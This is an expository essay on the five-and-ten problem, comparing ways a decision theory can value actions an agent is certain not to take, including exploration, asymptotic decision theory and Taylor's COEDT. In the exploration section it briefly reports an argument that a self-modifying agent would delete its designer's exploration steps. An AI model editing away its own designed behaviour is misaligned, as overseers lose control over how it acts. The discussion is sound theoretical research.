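The more familiar test for independence, whether P(A and B) equals P(A) × P(B), is useless here because both sides are 0 when A is an action the agent is certain not to take. Even an agent that thinks taking the note would prove the note worthless passes this test.

When the agent judges independence in this way, the value of the untaken action comes from an ordinary credence about the note. CDT also uses this credence to value the action. In Joyce's (2009) formula, the agent weights each hypothesis about how outcomes depend on its actions by its unconditional credence in that hypothesis. The two theories still differ in Newcomb's problem, where an EDT agent doesn't regard its choice as independent of what is in the closed box.

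The value could also come from what the agent believed before it became certain. Easwaran describes Jeffrey's rule for learning, in which evidence changes the probabilities of a set of alternatives but leaves every probability conditional on one of them the same, a requirement called rigidity. Suppose the trusting agent's credence in taking the $10 falls from 0.01 to 0. Its credence in getting $10 given that it takes the note was 1, and that conditional credence remains 1 if rigidity also applies to alternatives that end up with probability 0. The suspicious agent's conditional credence likewise remains 0. An agent that keeps its old valuations could also make the comparisons between untaken notes that Joyce found missing from Jeffrey's theory.

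Whether the agent keeps its old valuation of taking the $10 depends on how it updates. If it learns "I will take the $5" and adds this evidence to every condition it considers from then on, taking the $10 contradicts the evidence, as in case (c), and the agent loses that valuation.

Neither source helps an agent that was certain of its action from the start and has no view about whether its choice is independent of the note. Its designer would have to give it a value directly. This is less crude than using one stored number for every missing value, because the designer can specify different probabilities for different actions, but the designer must still know something about the notes.

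### Joyce's theory and the use of these functions in games

In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce developed a decision theory that allows such probabilities. The book's main technical result is a representation theorem. It shows that if an agent's preferences and its judgements about which things are more likely than others are orderly enough, there is a unique way to represent them with utilities and probabilities. EDT and CDT are both special cases of the general theory, and they differ in the kind of supposition under which the agent evaluates an action.

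In this theory, an agent can compare actions it is certain it won't take, because it can have preferences and beliefs under the supposition that it takes them. But a representation theorem only assigns numbers to attitudes that an agent already has. The theorem could represent both the trusting and the suspicious agent, and would not show that either was mistaken about the $10.

Game theorists need credences of this kind more often. A player may refrain from a move because of how her opponent would respond, so her choice depends on her beliefs about something she is certain will not happen. Halpern lists several game-theoretic ideas that researchers have analysed using primitive conditional probabilities or one of the two alternatives described below. In one such analysis, Battigalli and Siniscalchi condition on what a player could learn during the game and assign probabilities to the other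 players' strategies. A player can therefore use her beliefs about her opponent to evaluate the move she avoids, but the agent choosing between banknotes has no opponent to reason about.

### Infinitesimals and ordered lists

Suppose the agent assigns an infinitesimal credence ε (above 0 but below every positive real number) to taking the $10 and credence 1 − ε to taking the $5. If it is sure of getting the note it takes, the value of taking the $10 is 10ε/ε = 10. This repair keeps the ratio formula and slightly weakens the premise that the agent is certain. Benson-Tilsen suspected that the chicken rule might give untaken actions only infinitesimal probabilities, but those would be enough for this calculation.

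The result again depends on what the agent believes about the note. In case (a), the trusting agent could give credence ε − ε² to taking the $10 and getting $10, and ε² to taking it and getting nothing. The value of taking the $10 is then 10(ε − ε²)/ε = 10 − 10ε, which is infinitesimally below 10. If the agent swapped the two credences, the value would be 10ε, and the agent would take the $5.

Hájek objects that infinitesimal probabilities are "ineffable". In the usual constructions, mathematicians can prove that suitable infinitesimals exist but can't single out a particular one. This is a serious problem for someone who claims to have an exact infinitesimal credence that a dart will hit a given point. It matters less for the banknotes because, as Halpern points out, adding a single infinitesimal to the ordinary numbers is enough when there are finitely many worlds, and the choice of infinitesimal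 doesn't affect the agent's preferences. Hájek also notes that the relative frequency of an event can't be infinitesimal, so the agent could not work out ε from a record of its past choices.

The other alternative is a lexicographic probability system, an ordered list of probability functions. The economists Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel developed the version that Halpern discusses. To calculate a conditional probability, the agent applies the usual ratio formula to the first function on the list that gives the condition a positive probability. It compares two actions by their expected utilities under the first such function for each, and uses later functions only to break ties.

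The trusting agent's first function gives probability 1 to taking the $5 and getting $5, its second to taking the $10 and getting $10, and its third to taking the $10 and getting nothing. When the agent supposes that it takes the $10, it skips the first function and gets a value of 10 from the second. The suspicious agent has the second and third functions in the opposite order.

Halpern proves that the three approaches are closely related when there are finitely many worlds. Every Popper function corresponds to exactly one ordered list in which each probability function assigns 1 to something that all the earlier ones assign 0. Lists without this restriction can express the same preferences as infinitesimal probabilities, and both can make distinctions that Popper functions can't. Suppose one of two worlds has probability 1/2 + ε and the other 1/2 − ε, where ε is infinitesimal. An agent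 with these credences would rather win $1 in the first world than $1 in the second, but would prefer any larger prize in the second. A Popper function assigns the two worlds equal probability.

This difference could matter if the alternative to the $10 note were a guaranteed $10. A trusting agent with infinitesimal credences would choose the guaranteed money, because it is worth 10 while the note is worth 10 − 10ε. With a Popper function, both would be worth exactly 10. When the alternative is $5, all three approaches lead a trusting agent to take the $10.

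The approaches differ more when there are infinitely many worlds. Infinitesimals are then more general than lists, and Popper functions match the lists only under countable additivity, the assumption that the probability of some event in an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events occurring is the sum of the events' probabilities. *Conditional Probability Is Not Countably Additive* argues that if conditional probability is primitive, it does not satisfy this assumption. That would be a drawback in much of probability theory, but it does not affect a problem with three worlds.

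Halpern suggests thinking of the functions on a list as hypotheses about how the world works, each of which the agent adopts only if it has to discard the one before. For an agent certain it will take the $5, the second hypothesis is its best explanation of how it could have taken the $10 instead. If that explanation is that it misread its own code, it may still expect the note to be worth $10. If the explanation is that a cosmic ray damaged the agent, as in Soares and Fallenstein's example, it may expect to drop or tear up the note, and so it takes the $5.

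## Making the agent uncertain of its action

A common reply to the five-and-ten problem is that no real agent is ever quite certain of what it will do. Even an agent that knows its source code perfectly can't have perfect knowledge of its hardware, and a cosmic ray could make its program return 10 when it should return 5. The agent's credence in taking the $10 would then be tiny but above 0, so the ratio formula would give that option a value.

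Demski and Garrabrant raise two objections to this reply. First, the uncertainty often leaves spurious proofs intact. An agent that is 95% certain it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake within that 95%. Second, a value can be defined without being reasonable, because an agent comparing its options doesn't usually want to know what would happen if its hardware failed.

### A value that describes a malfunction

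In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent chooses between a left path and a right path, and is confident that it almost always goes left. It could go right if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but then it would be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. The agent therefore expects going right to turn out badly, so it goes left. Demski and Garrabrant say that if this is why the agent always goes left, it has gone wrong. The agent hasn't considered the right path itself, which could lead somewhere much better.

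Soares and Fallenstein's agent is in the same position. It expects to take the better of two actions only if cosmic rays disrupt it, so if it takes that action, it expects to pay a large sum to have someone reset it. EDT can therefore rank the worse action above the better one, even though both have well-defined values.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen with the banknotes. Suppose the agent takes the $5 whenever it works properly. A fault with probability one in a million makes it take the $10, and also does $100 worth of damage. The agent ends up $90 worse off whenever it takes the $10, so the ratio formula gives that option a value of −90, and the agent takes the $5. (In the earlier calculations, any positive credence gave a value of 10, but there the agent's total didn't depend on why it took the note.)

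Experience would not correct this agent. If it faced the choice ten million times, it would take the $10 about ten times and lose $90 each of those times, as it expected.

Suppose the designer also makes the agent take the $10 at random in 1% of its choices, independently of any fault. A fault then causes only about one in 10,000 of the cases where the agent takes the $10. The expected damage is $100 / 10,000, or 1 cent, so the value of taking the $10 is about $9.99 and the agent prefers it. The table shows how the value depends on the probability of a random choice.

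| Probability of taking the $10 at random | Share of $10 choices due to a fault | Value of taking the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −90 |
| 0.000001 | 50% | −40 |
| 0.00001 | 9.1% | 0.91 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99% | 9.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 9.99 |

For the value to exceed 5, random choices of the $10 must be more than 19 times as common as faults. A little uncertainty is therefore enough only if most of it comes from cases in which the agent takes the $10 and nothing else is wrong.

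### Epsilon-exploration

Epsilon-exploration means taking each action with some small probability epsilon, whatever its estimated value. The 1% of random choices in the example are a simple form of it. The agent in that example already believed that an undamaged agent would get $10 from the note. The suspicious agent would still value the note at 0 after the designer added random choices, but it would now sometimes take the note and could learn from the result. Demski and Garrabrant say that an agent can eventually learn realistic values for its actions if it explores and plays similar games often enough, and if its hypotheses adequately cover the world it is in.

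A single rich trader could make the earlier agent keep taking the $5. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant adds exploration to that agent, and the new version works as follows.

```
Each day:
    if the probability of returning 5 is below epsilon, return 5
    if the probability of returning 10 is below epsilon, return 10
    if returning 5 has the higher conditional expected utility, return 5
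    otherwise, return 10
```

The program explores without random numbers, by taking any action to which it assigns too low a probability. Suppose epsilon is 0.01 and the rich trader has made the $10 look worthless. If a share in "the agent returns 10" costs a tenth of a cent, the second rule applies and the agent returns 10, so the share's buyers make a large profit. If the share costs 20 cents, neither of the first two rules applies and the agent returns 5, so its sellers profit. Traders who exploit these pricing errors push the price towards 1 cent. The agent then returns 10 on about one day in a hundred, in a pattern that no reasonably fast trader can predict.

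Each time this happens, the rich trader has to pay out a dollar on each conditional contract it sold for about a cent, and it can't afford to do this indefinitely. Once it has lost enough money, better-informed traders set the price, and the agent learns that the $10 note is worth $10 and starts to take it on purpose. From then on, the agent takes the $5 only to explore.

Garrabrant states the result as convergence to taking the $10 on all but an epsilon share of days. More exactly, the "lower density" of days on which the agent takes the $5 is at most epsilon. This means that the share of such days so far keeps returning to epsilon or below, or arbitrarily close above it, but it may not stay there. If epsilon is 1%, exploring costs the agent about 5 cents a day on average.

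All of this depends on repetition, but the original problem is a single choice. Garrabrant answers that the agent has data from simpler versions of itself, which explored in earlier and easier problems. A commenter under *Musings on Exploration*, a 2018 post that opposes exploration steps, gives the example of an agent with a brain of size 10¹⁰⁰⁰. It can simulate an agent with a brain of size 10⁹⁹⁹ in a five-and-ten problem and learn how that agent's choice is related to its payoff. Any particular agent has only a small chance of exploring, but enough of them explore for larger agents to learn from smaller ones.

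### Why the agent must not foresee its exploration

Exploration keeps the agent's credence in taking the $10 above 0 only if the agent doesn't know whether it is exploring. Suppose a designer has the agent roll a hundred-sided die and explore if it comes up 1. If the agent sees the die before it compares the notes, then 99 times out of 100 it knows that it won't explore. If it is certain that it will take the $5 on those occasions, its credence in taking the $10 is 0, and the calculation again gives 0/0.

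Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent that knew when it would explore could treat exploration as a separate case. It might learn that the $10 note pays $10 on exploring days and draw no conclusion about other days. Since exploration may be its only source of data about some actions, the design has to make the agent apply that data to its ordinary choices.

Demski and Garrabrant therefore recommend the kind of rule Garrabrant's agent follows, where an agent that is too sure of its action takes a different one. If this agent foresaw that it would explore by taking the $10 today, it would be too sure of the $10 and would take the $5. The rule resembles the chicken rule, except that a high probability triggers it instead of a proof. But an agent with a sound proof system never triggers the chicken rule, whereas an exploring agent must sometimes take the inferior action.

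### The cost of bad actions

Losing five cents a day to exploration is minor, but in other problems an exploratory action could be disastrous. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, each with one fatal action that it explores with probability 0.001. Its chance of surviving is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it keeps exploring forever in a world with irreversible traps, it will eventually fall into one. Garrabrant calls the harm from such actions the obvious problem with exploration.

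*Musings on Exploration* argues that an agent able to edit its own code would probably remove its exploration steps, because it would expect to do better without them. The post proposes that the agent explore only when it believes an action is not an irreversible trap and expects the information to be worth more than what it gives up by exploring. However, an agent that is wrongly certain that the $10 is worthless, whatever happens, expects to learn nothing useful by taking it. The post notes a similar failure in AIXI, which can follow a fixed series of actions forever if its prior assigns a high enough probability to terrible punishment for doing anything else. It suggests having the agent ask a human to choose whenever the agent suspects a trap.

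A commenter disagrees that the agent would remove its exploration steps. If exploration is useful and the agent can recognise this, the agent has a reason to keep exploring. An agent that deleted its chicken rule would lose its ability to reason about the actions it doesn't take. The commenter thinks exploration may be similar, but that the analogy might not hold once researchers understand both better.

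### When exploring differs from acting as usual

Garrabrant has a more serious objection. An exploring agent can take an action because it looks best or because the exploration rule requires it, and the consequences may differ between the two cases. For example, someone who predicts the agent may expect its usual action but not its exploratory one.

In Garrabrant's variant of the banknote problem, the agent receives the value of the note it takes, plus 100 times the probability its logical inductor assigns to the agent taking the $5. (He divides the total by 1,000 to keep utilities small, which doesn't affect the choice.) This is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor knows only what the agent knows. The table gives approximate payoffs for an agent with an epsilon of 1%.

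| | Agent that usually takes the $5 | Agent that usually takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability of taking the $5** | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| **Reward for that prediction** | 99 | 1 |
| **Total on days it takes the $5** | 104 | 6 |
| **Total on days it takes the $10** | 109 | 11 |
| **Average over all days** | 104.05 | 10.95 |

The agent in the first column receives nearly ten times as much as the agent in the second. But in both columns, days on which the agent takes the $10 pay 5 more than days on which it takes the $5. The inductor can't tell which days are exploration days, so the prediction and its reward are the same on those days as on others. An agent that usually takes the $5 therefore learns from its explorations that the $10 is better, and starts usually taking the $10. The predictions change to match, and the agent ends up in the second column. There, it learns from its explorations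 that the $5 is worse, so it never returns to the first column.

The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the agent starts out cooperating. Its random defections don't affect what the opponent predicts, so it gets 3 instead of 2 when it defects. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect this, and both end up with 1. If the agent now cooperates at random, it gets 0 instead of 1, which seems to confirm that defecting is right.

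When the predictor can't foresee exploration, an exploratory choice is no evidence about the prediction. The agent then learns to choose as CDT would, so exploration removes the main difference between EDT and CDT. Garrabrant says that a much more powerful predictor would avoid this particular difficulty, because it would know when the agent was about to explore. Taking the $5 while exploring would then earn the large reward, and taking the $10 would lose it.

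Demski and Garrabrant use a job interview to show how exploration can mislead an agent about the value of a policy. An agent that explores, in a world of other agents that explore, applies to be a security guard. The interviewer wants someone with too much integrity to steal even if they could get away with it, and is either an excellent judge of character or able to read the agent's source code. A theft that happened only through exploration might be profitable, because the interviewer might be unable to predict it or see no point in punishing a single anomaly. An agent that steals as a matter of policy will seem much less trustworthy. If the agent uses its exploratory thefts to estimate the value of stealing, it will therefore overestimate how well that policy would turn out.

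Exploration can also make an action look worse than it is. In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent gets a utility of 0.5 for staying where it is and 1 for crossing a bridge. But if it crosses as an exploration step, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. An agent that crosses only to explore never crosses successfully, so it estimates the value of crossing at 0 and stays where it is. The cosmic-ray problem has the same structure, with a fault in place of exploration.

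*Musings on Exploration* opposes exploration steps but considers Troll Bridge an unfair argument against them, because the troll punishes the agent for experimenting, which is how one learns what causes what. The post suggests that a human might also fail if the troll blew up the bridge whenever someone crossed it out of curiosity.

None of these objections affects the ordinary choice between two banknotes, because nobody predicts the agent or punishes it for exploring, and the $10 note is worth the same whether the agent takes it on purpose or at random.

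### Letting exploration fade

An agent that explores 1% of the time forever never gets closer to acting optimally. *Density Zero Exploration*, a 2017 post that credits its idea to Garrabrant, looks for an exploration rate that falls to 0 but still bankrupts a rich trader who keeps betting against a good action.

The agent can't let its exploration rate fall too quickly. If it explores with probability 1/2ⁿ on day n, the probabilities add up to 1, so the expected number of explorations over all days is only 1. A rich enough trader can pay for the few bets it loses and still have enough money to mislead the agent forever. With a rate of 1/n, which falls more slowly, the expected number of explorations is about 7.5 after 1,000 days and 14.4 after a million, and it grows without limit. A trader who bets against the good action every day will therefore run out of money eventually, even though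 the agent explores on a smaller and smaller share of days.

The trader could get around this by betting only on days whose numbers are powers of two. The agent explores on days 2, 4, 8 and so on with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which again add up to 1. If these explorations were independent, there would be about a 29% chance that the agent never explored on any of those days. This matters if choices on those days are especially important.

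The post's solution is to explore infinitely often on every infinite set of days that a fast program can pick out. Traders in the market can target only sets of this kind. The designer gives each such set X a positive weight p(X), with the weights adding to 1. On day n, the probability of exploring is the sum of p(X) / k over all the sets X that include that day, where day n is the kth day in X.

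Suppose the powers of two have a weight of 0.001. The agent then explores with probability at least 0.001/k on the kth power of two, and these probabilities add up to infinity. The daily probability across all the sets still approaches 0. But the guarantee may take a very long time to matter. The expected number of explorations from that term alone would reach 1 only after about 10⁴³⁴ powers of two.

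*A Difficulty with Density Zero Exploration*, published in March 2018, found a gap in the obvious proof that the agent explores infinitely often. The proof supposes that exploration stops and then describes a trader that gets rich by selling shares in "the agent explores today". But if the market takes a very long time to learn whether the agent explored, the trader's possible debts can grow without limit while it waits. If it limits its debts, it makes too few sales to earn unlimited money, because the price of the shares is also falling. The author still expected that the agent does explore infinitely often.

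In a later update, the author withdrew the objection, calling it correct but not very relevant. The proof works if, on some infinite subset of the days in question, the news about exploration always arrives within a suitable time. The agent must then explore infinitely often on that subset, and therefore on the larger set of days.

Fading exploration has two further limits. Lowering the exploration rate does not remove traps, and *Density Zero Exploration* notes that its two aims conflict if a single action could destroy all value forever. Rare actions are also harder to value accurately. *Musings on Exploration* notes that an error in the numerator of the ratio formula grows when the agent divides by a small probability. If the numerator is off by 0.01, the value of an action with probability 0.01 is off by 1, which is too little to reverse the order of the banknotes. At a probability of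 0.001, the value is off by 10, which could reverse it.

### Optimism about untested actions

Unlike the earlier exploring agents, asymptotic decision theory doesn't condition on actions, so it doesn't need exploration. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, from September 2018, describes an agent that considers a list of "embedders", which are functions that take a strategy and return a payoff. Each embedder is a guess about how payoffs depend on what the agent does, and it returns a payoff even for strategies that the agent is certain not to use.

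The agent first applies a "reality filter". It puts itself into each embedder and discards those that return a different payoff from the one the agent expects in reality. For each remaining embedder, it finds the strategy with the highest payoff. It then chooses the embedder whose best strategy has the highest payoff, and uses that strategy.

Here is how this could work with the banknotes, using three made-up embedders.

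| Embedder | Payoff for taking the $5 | Payoff for taking the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | 5 | 10 |
| **Gloomy** | 5 | 0 |
| **Rosy** | 5 | 50 |

Suppose the agent has always taken the $5 and expects to continue. All three embedders correctly return 5 for this behaviour, so they all pass the filter. The rosy one has the highest payoff, so the agent takes the $10 and gets $10. As it learns to expect this, the rosy and gloomy embedders fail the filter. Only the accurate one remains, and the agent keeps taking the $10.

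An agent that followed the gloomy embedder, which undervalues the $10, would take the $5 and never find its mistake. Optimism prevents this if any other embedder passes the filter and gives the $10 a payoff above 5, because the agent follows that one instead. If an embedder overvalues the $10, the agent takes the $10 and thereby tests the estimate. The method avoids 0/0, but it is no longer a form of EDT.

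The new theory was also meant to handle predictors better. In one problem from the writeup, the agent gets $1,000 for choosing the second of two actions, plus $1,000,000 multiplied by the probability its logical inductor assigns to it choosing the first. An exploring agent learns to choose the second action, for the same reason it takes the $10 in Garrabrant's variant, and earns about $1,000 a round. The newer agent puts the strategy "always choose the first action" into an embedder that uses it for both the prediction and the choice. This earns $1,000,000, so an agent that learns to use this embedder chooses the first action.

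Optimism works only if the list of embedders is finite. Suppose a button always gives the agent an electric shock. One embedder could predict that the shocks stop after the first press and rewards follow forever, another that they stop after the second, and so on. With an infinite list, some embedder always fits every shock so far and predicts rewards from the next press onwards, so the agent never stops pressing. The theory also optimises each choice separately, so it doesn't naturally handle plans that involve a series of choices.

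One of the original theorems is also false, according to the writeup. It was supposed to show that an agent choosing the best strategy for an embedder does at least as well in the long run as any strategy on its list. In the counterexample, an opponent runs the agent's own decision procedure to predict which of two boxes it will take, and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is shiny, which makes it worth an extra $10 to the agent. The agent takes each box about half the time and averages about $5 a round, because the money is never in the box it takes. An agent that always took the plain box would average about $500.

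The theory's results are less clear in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each most wants to go straight while the other swerves. An earlier post, *Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, argued that two agents following the theory would crash. Each would adopt an embedder in which the other driver adapts to whatever strategy the agent tries, so each would go straight and expect the other to swerve. The September writeup replied that repeated crashes would contradict this embedder, which would then fail the reality filter.

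A month later, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* found that the agents would still sometimes crash because of a different embedder, in which the other driver is an identical agent but doesn't respond to the strategy being tried. Going straight looks better in this embedder than it is, because an agent that goes straight should expect its double to go straight too.

The agent could correct this by using its expected utility conditional on going straight, but then a rich trader could again distort the estimate for any option the agent never chose. The post instead adds a second filter, which multiplies the difference between an embedder's payoff and the conditional estimate by the probability that the agent will choose that option. If the agent almost certainly won't choose it, the product is close to 0, so a bad conditional estimate can't exclude the embedder. The agent then relies on the embedder's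 own payoff and can remain optimistic about options it hasn't tried.

The post proves that with both filters, the agent's average shortfall relative to an agent that always chooses the best strategy for the true embedder goes to zero in the long run. The proof requires the true embedder to be on the finite list and to pass both filters. The author describes guaranteeing this as the largest obstacle to extending the result to a growing list.

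A commenter on the post questions how much the repair achieves. The logical inductor's own conditional estimates, treated as an embedder, always pass both filters, and according to the commenter, no other embedder that passes them can offer the agent more. The commenter knows of no example in which the repaired theory does better than the exploring agent it was meant to replace. The commenter also considers the standard the theory meets weak, because if a predictor can't foresee exploration, choosing the best strategy for the true embedder still means taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

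## Values defined by limits and the choice among self-consistent beliefs

An agent that is certain it will take the $5 can keep a mistaken estimate of the $10 only while its credence in taking the $10 is exactly 0. In *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, Taylor asks whether this instability could be used to build a version of EDT that always takes the $10. Her agent never explores, so it never loses money by taking the $5. Instead, it relies on what slightly less certain agents would expect.

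The general idea is to define the missing value as a limit. Let P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on be fully mixed beliefs, meaning that each of them gives positive probability to every possibility under consideration. Suppose they converge to the agent's actual belief P, in which taking the $10 has probability 0. The agent then sets

EU(take the $10) = the limit of EUₙ(take the $10) as n grows

where EUₙ is the expected utility under Pₙ. If every Pₙ respects the rule that the agent gets the note it takes, every EUₙ is 10. The limit is then also 10, so the agent takes the $10.

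P alone does not determine the limit, which also depends on which nearby beliefs are used to approach P. The agent that thinks the $10 note is worthless could approach the same P through beliefs in which the note pays nothing, and its limit would be 0. Taylor's design takes the nearby beliefs from the programs that describe the agent and its world.

### From questions to reflective distributions

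Taylor calls her theory COEDT, for EDT with conditional oracles. It starts with a finite set of programs that always halt and return 0 or 1. The programs can ask an oracle questions that each mention four programs:

Is M₁ more likely to return 1, given that N₁ returns 1, than M₂ is, given that N₂ returns 1?

In the five-and-ten problem, M₁ and M₂ are both the universe program, which returns 1 if the agent takes the $10 and 0 if it takes the $5. N₁ returns 1 when the agent takes the $10, and N₂ returns 1 when it takes the $5. The agent asks the oracle whether the universe program is more likely to return 1 if it takes the $10 than if it takes the $5. It takes the $10 if the oracle answers yes and the $5 if it answers no. A universe program can represent a payoff between 0 and 1 by returning 1 with probability equal to the payoff.

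A conditional oracle is a complete list of yes-or-no answers to these questions. Since there are finitely many programs, there are finitely many possible oracles. An oracle distribution gives each one a probability. On any run, every program uses the same oracle, drawn at random from the distribution.

An oracle distribution Q determines how likely each program is to return 1, and so determines the correct answers to many of the questions. Q "weakly leads to" another distribution Q′ if Q′ always answers these questions correctly. The definition avoids division by comparing two products, whose probabilities all come from Q:

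P(M₁ and N₁) × P(N₂) and P(M₂ and N₂) × P(N₁)

(Each letter stands for the event that the program returns 1.) Q′ must answer yes with probability 1 if the first product is larger, and no with probability 1 if the second is larger. If they are equal, Q′ may answer in any way. When N₁ or N₂ has probability 0, both products are 0, so the oracle's answer is unconstrained, just as the value of 0/0 is.

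Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes to the agent's question. The agent takes the $10 with probability q and always scores 1 when it does, so the first product is q × (1 − q). It never scores 1 by taking the $5, so the second product is 0.

| q | First product | Answer that "weakly leads to" requires | Answer required after taking limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | Yes |
| 0.000001 | About 0.000001 | Yes | Yes |
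| 0.5 | 0.25 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | None | Yes |

An oracle that always answers no weakly leads to itself, because nothing constrains its answer once the agent is certain that it will take the $5. This is the same self-confirming belief as before.

Taylor removes it by starting only from fully mixed distributions, which give every possible oracle positive probability, and then adding the limits. If fully mixed distributions Qₙ converge to Q, each Qₙ weakly leads to some Q′ₙ, and the Q′ₙ converge to Q′, then Q leads to Q′. This new relation is the closure of the "weakly leads to" relation over fully mixed distributions. In the table, the distributions just above q = 0 all require a yes, so the one at q = 0 must too.

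Q also leads to any weighted mixture of the distributions obtained this way. Taylor adds the mixtures for a technical reason and says they might be unnecessary. A distribution is "reflective" if it leads to itself. She proves that every reflective distribution also weakly leads to itself, and that the converse holds for fully mixed distributions.

### Why a reflective distribution exists

Taylor uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that at least one distribution satisfies this strict definition. The theorem concerns a rule that assigns a set of points to each point in a closed, bounded and convex region. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If each assigned set is a nonempty convex subset of the region, and the rule also holds in the limit, then some point belongs to its own assigned set.

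Here the points are oracle distributions, and the rule assigns to each distribution all those it leads to. The mixtures make each set convex. To show that no set is empty, Taylor takes any distribution Q and blends it with smaller and smaller amounts of a fully mixed one, which gives a sequence of fully mixed distributions that converges to Q. Each of these weakly leads to some distribution, and because the region is closed and bounded, a subsequence of the resulting distributions converges. Q leads to the limit of that subsequence. Taking the closure makes the rule hold in the limit, and Taylor proves that adding mixtures doesn't undo this. Kakutani's theorem then gives a distribution that leads to itself.

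This proof covers every finite set of programs of the kind Taylor describes, so COEDT has at least one answer in each such problem. The proof doesn't guarantee that there is only one answer, or that the answer is good. Taylor proves separately that the answer is good in the banknote problem.

1. Let Q be any reflective distribution. Q is then a mixture of distributions that it reaches as limits from fully mixed distributions.
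2. Each fully mixed distribution gives some probability to both answers, so the agent sometimes takes each note.
3. Both conditional probabilities therefore exist. The agent scores 1 with probability 1 if it takes the $10, and with probability 0 if it takes the $5.
4. Any distribution that answers correctly must say yes with probability 1. This remains true in the limit, and in any mixture of limits.
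5. Q therefore says yes with probability 1, and the agent takes the $10.

The agent ends up certain that it will take the $10, so its credence in taking the $5 is 0. COEDT can still value the $5 correctly, because it computes that value from distributions near Q.

### Trembling hands

Taylor compares her condition to trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1975. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Suppose two players each receive $10 if both press a button and nothing otherwise. Neither player pressing is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who presses alone gains nothing.

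Selten supposed that each player's hand might slip and play the wrong strategy. The *mirix stanford report*, on a May 2015 workshop that Taylor attended, describes this idea using a sequence of altered games in which players must use every strategy with at least some small probability. An equilibrium of the original game is trembling-hand perfect if equilibria of the altered games converge to it as the minimum probabilities shrink to 0. If the other player might press by accident with probability e, pressing is worth 10e and not pressing is worth 0. Both players would then choose to press, so the equilibrium in which neither presses fails the test.

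COEDT rejects the $5 belief in much the same way. But in Selten's theory players' hands tremble independently, whereas in COEDT all the programs consult the same oracle, so an unusual oracle can change several programs' behaviour at once. This difference matters once there are three banknotes, but not when there are only two.

### Fifteen dollars

The agent's question compares two actions, so Taylor handles more than two by splitting the agent into parts. One part chooses between an action and passing control to another part, which chooses between the remaining actions. To test the design, she adds a $15 note and scores the three notes 0, 1/2 and 1.

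The part in control might never pass control on, because it expects the other part to choose badly. The other part would then have no reason to choose well. Taylor argued that fully mixed distributions prevent this, because they always give some probability to control being passed on, and that the agent would take the $15. She later added a note that the problem does sometimes arise.

The comment behind her note describes an agent with two parts. The first part chooses between 0 and passing control to the second, which chooses between 1/2 and 1. In dollar terms, the first part can take the $5 or pass, and the second part then takes the $10 or the $15. The second part can settle on the $10 because it expects that if it chooses the $15, the first part will take the $5.

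Here is one nearby distribution that would justify this.

| Opening part | Closing part's choice | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes control | $10 | 0.9898 | 1/2 |
| Takes the $5 | $15 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Passes control | $15 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Takes the $5 | $10 | 0.0001 | 0 |

The closing part's program returns an answer even when the opening part keeps control, so the agent can condition on that answer. If the answer is the $15, the expected score is 0.0001 / 0.0101, or about 0.01. If it is the $10, the expected score is almost 0.5. In the correct answers, therefore, the closing part chooses the $10 and the opening part passes control. These answers stay the same as the three small probabilities shrink, with the one that starts at 0.01 remaining much larger than the other two. Taking the $10 is thus reflective, even though the $15 is available.

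Taylor describes the opening part's behaviour as an irrational threat that matters even though it has probability 0. The threat is irrational because the $5 is worse than any possible outcome of passing control.

Whether this can happen depends on the order in which the parts consider the notes. If the opening part chooses between the $15 and passing, it always takes the $15, which scores 1, while passing scores at most 1/2. If it chooses between the $10 and passing, it can wrongly take the $10, because in the nearby distributions passing may almost always coincide with the closing part taking the $5. A designer who wanted to put the $15 first would already have to know that it was the best note.

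Independent trembles would solve this. The opening part would be equally likely to pass control whichever note the closing part chose, so the closing part would do better with the $15. Taylor instead suggests letting the oracle give more than two answers, so that the agent can choose among all three notes at once. Taking the $15 would then score 1 in every nearby distribution. She adds that irrational threats would remain a serious problem where an agent makes several choices in a row, or where several agents share the same payoff.

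### The limit depends on the route

The three notes illustrate a general weakness of defining values by limits. Two sequences of beliefs can converge to the same belief and still give an untaken action different values.

The earlier example of a damaging fault shows this in a single choice. The agent normally takes the $5, but it takes the $10 with probability e by exploring, which is worth 10, and with probability f through the fault, which is worth −90. So

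EU(take the $10) = (10e − 90f) / (e + f)

Both e and f go to 0, so in the limit the agent is certain that it will take the $5 and that nothing will go wrong. The value of taking the $10 depends on how quickly f shrinks compared with e.

| Exploration probability e | Value if f = e² | Value if f = e |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | −40 |
| 0.01 | 9.01 | −40 |
| 0.001 | 9.90 | −40 |
| 0.0001 | 9.99 | −40 |
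| Limit | 10 | −40 |

If exploration shrinks faster than the fault, for example with e = f², the limit is −90. Fixing the ratio of f to e can give any value between −90 and 10. An ordered list of probability functions gives the same range of results, depending on whether exploration comes before the fault, after it, or in the same function.

In a forum discussion of EDT, one participant proposed adding random noise to an agent's actions and letting the noise go to zero. The participant thought this would work unless the result depended on the choice of procedure, which seemed unlikely to them. Taylor replied with a link to her post on COEDT. The participant is right about noise that affects only which banknote the agent takes, since the $10 is then worth 10 at every level of noise. But the result can depend on the procedure when some other unlikely event, such as the fault, becomes relevant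 if we suppose that the agent takes the $10.

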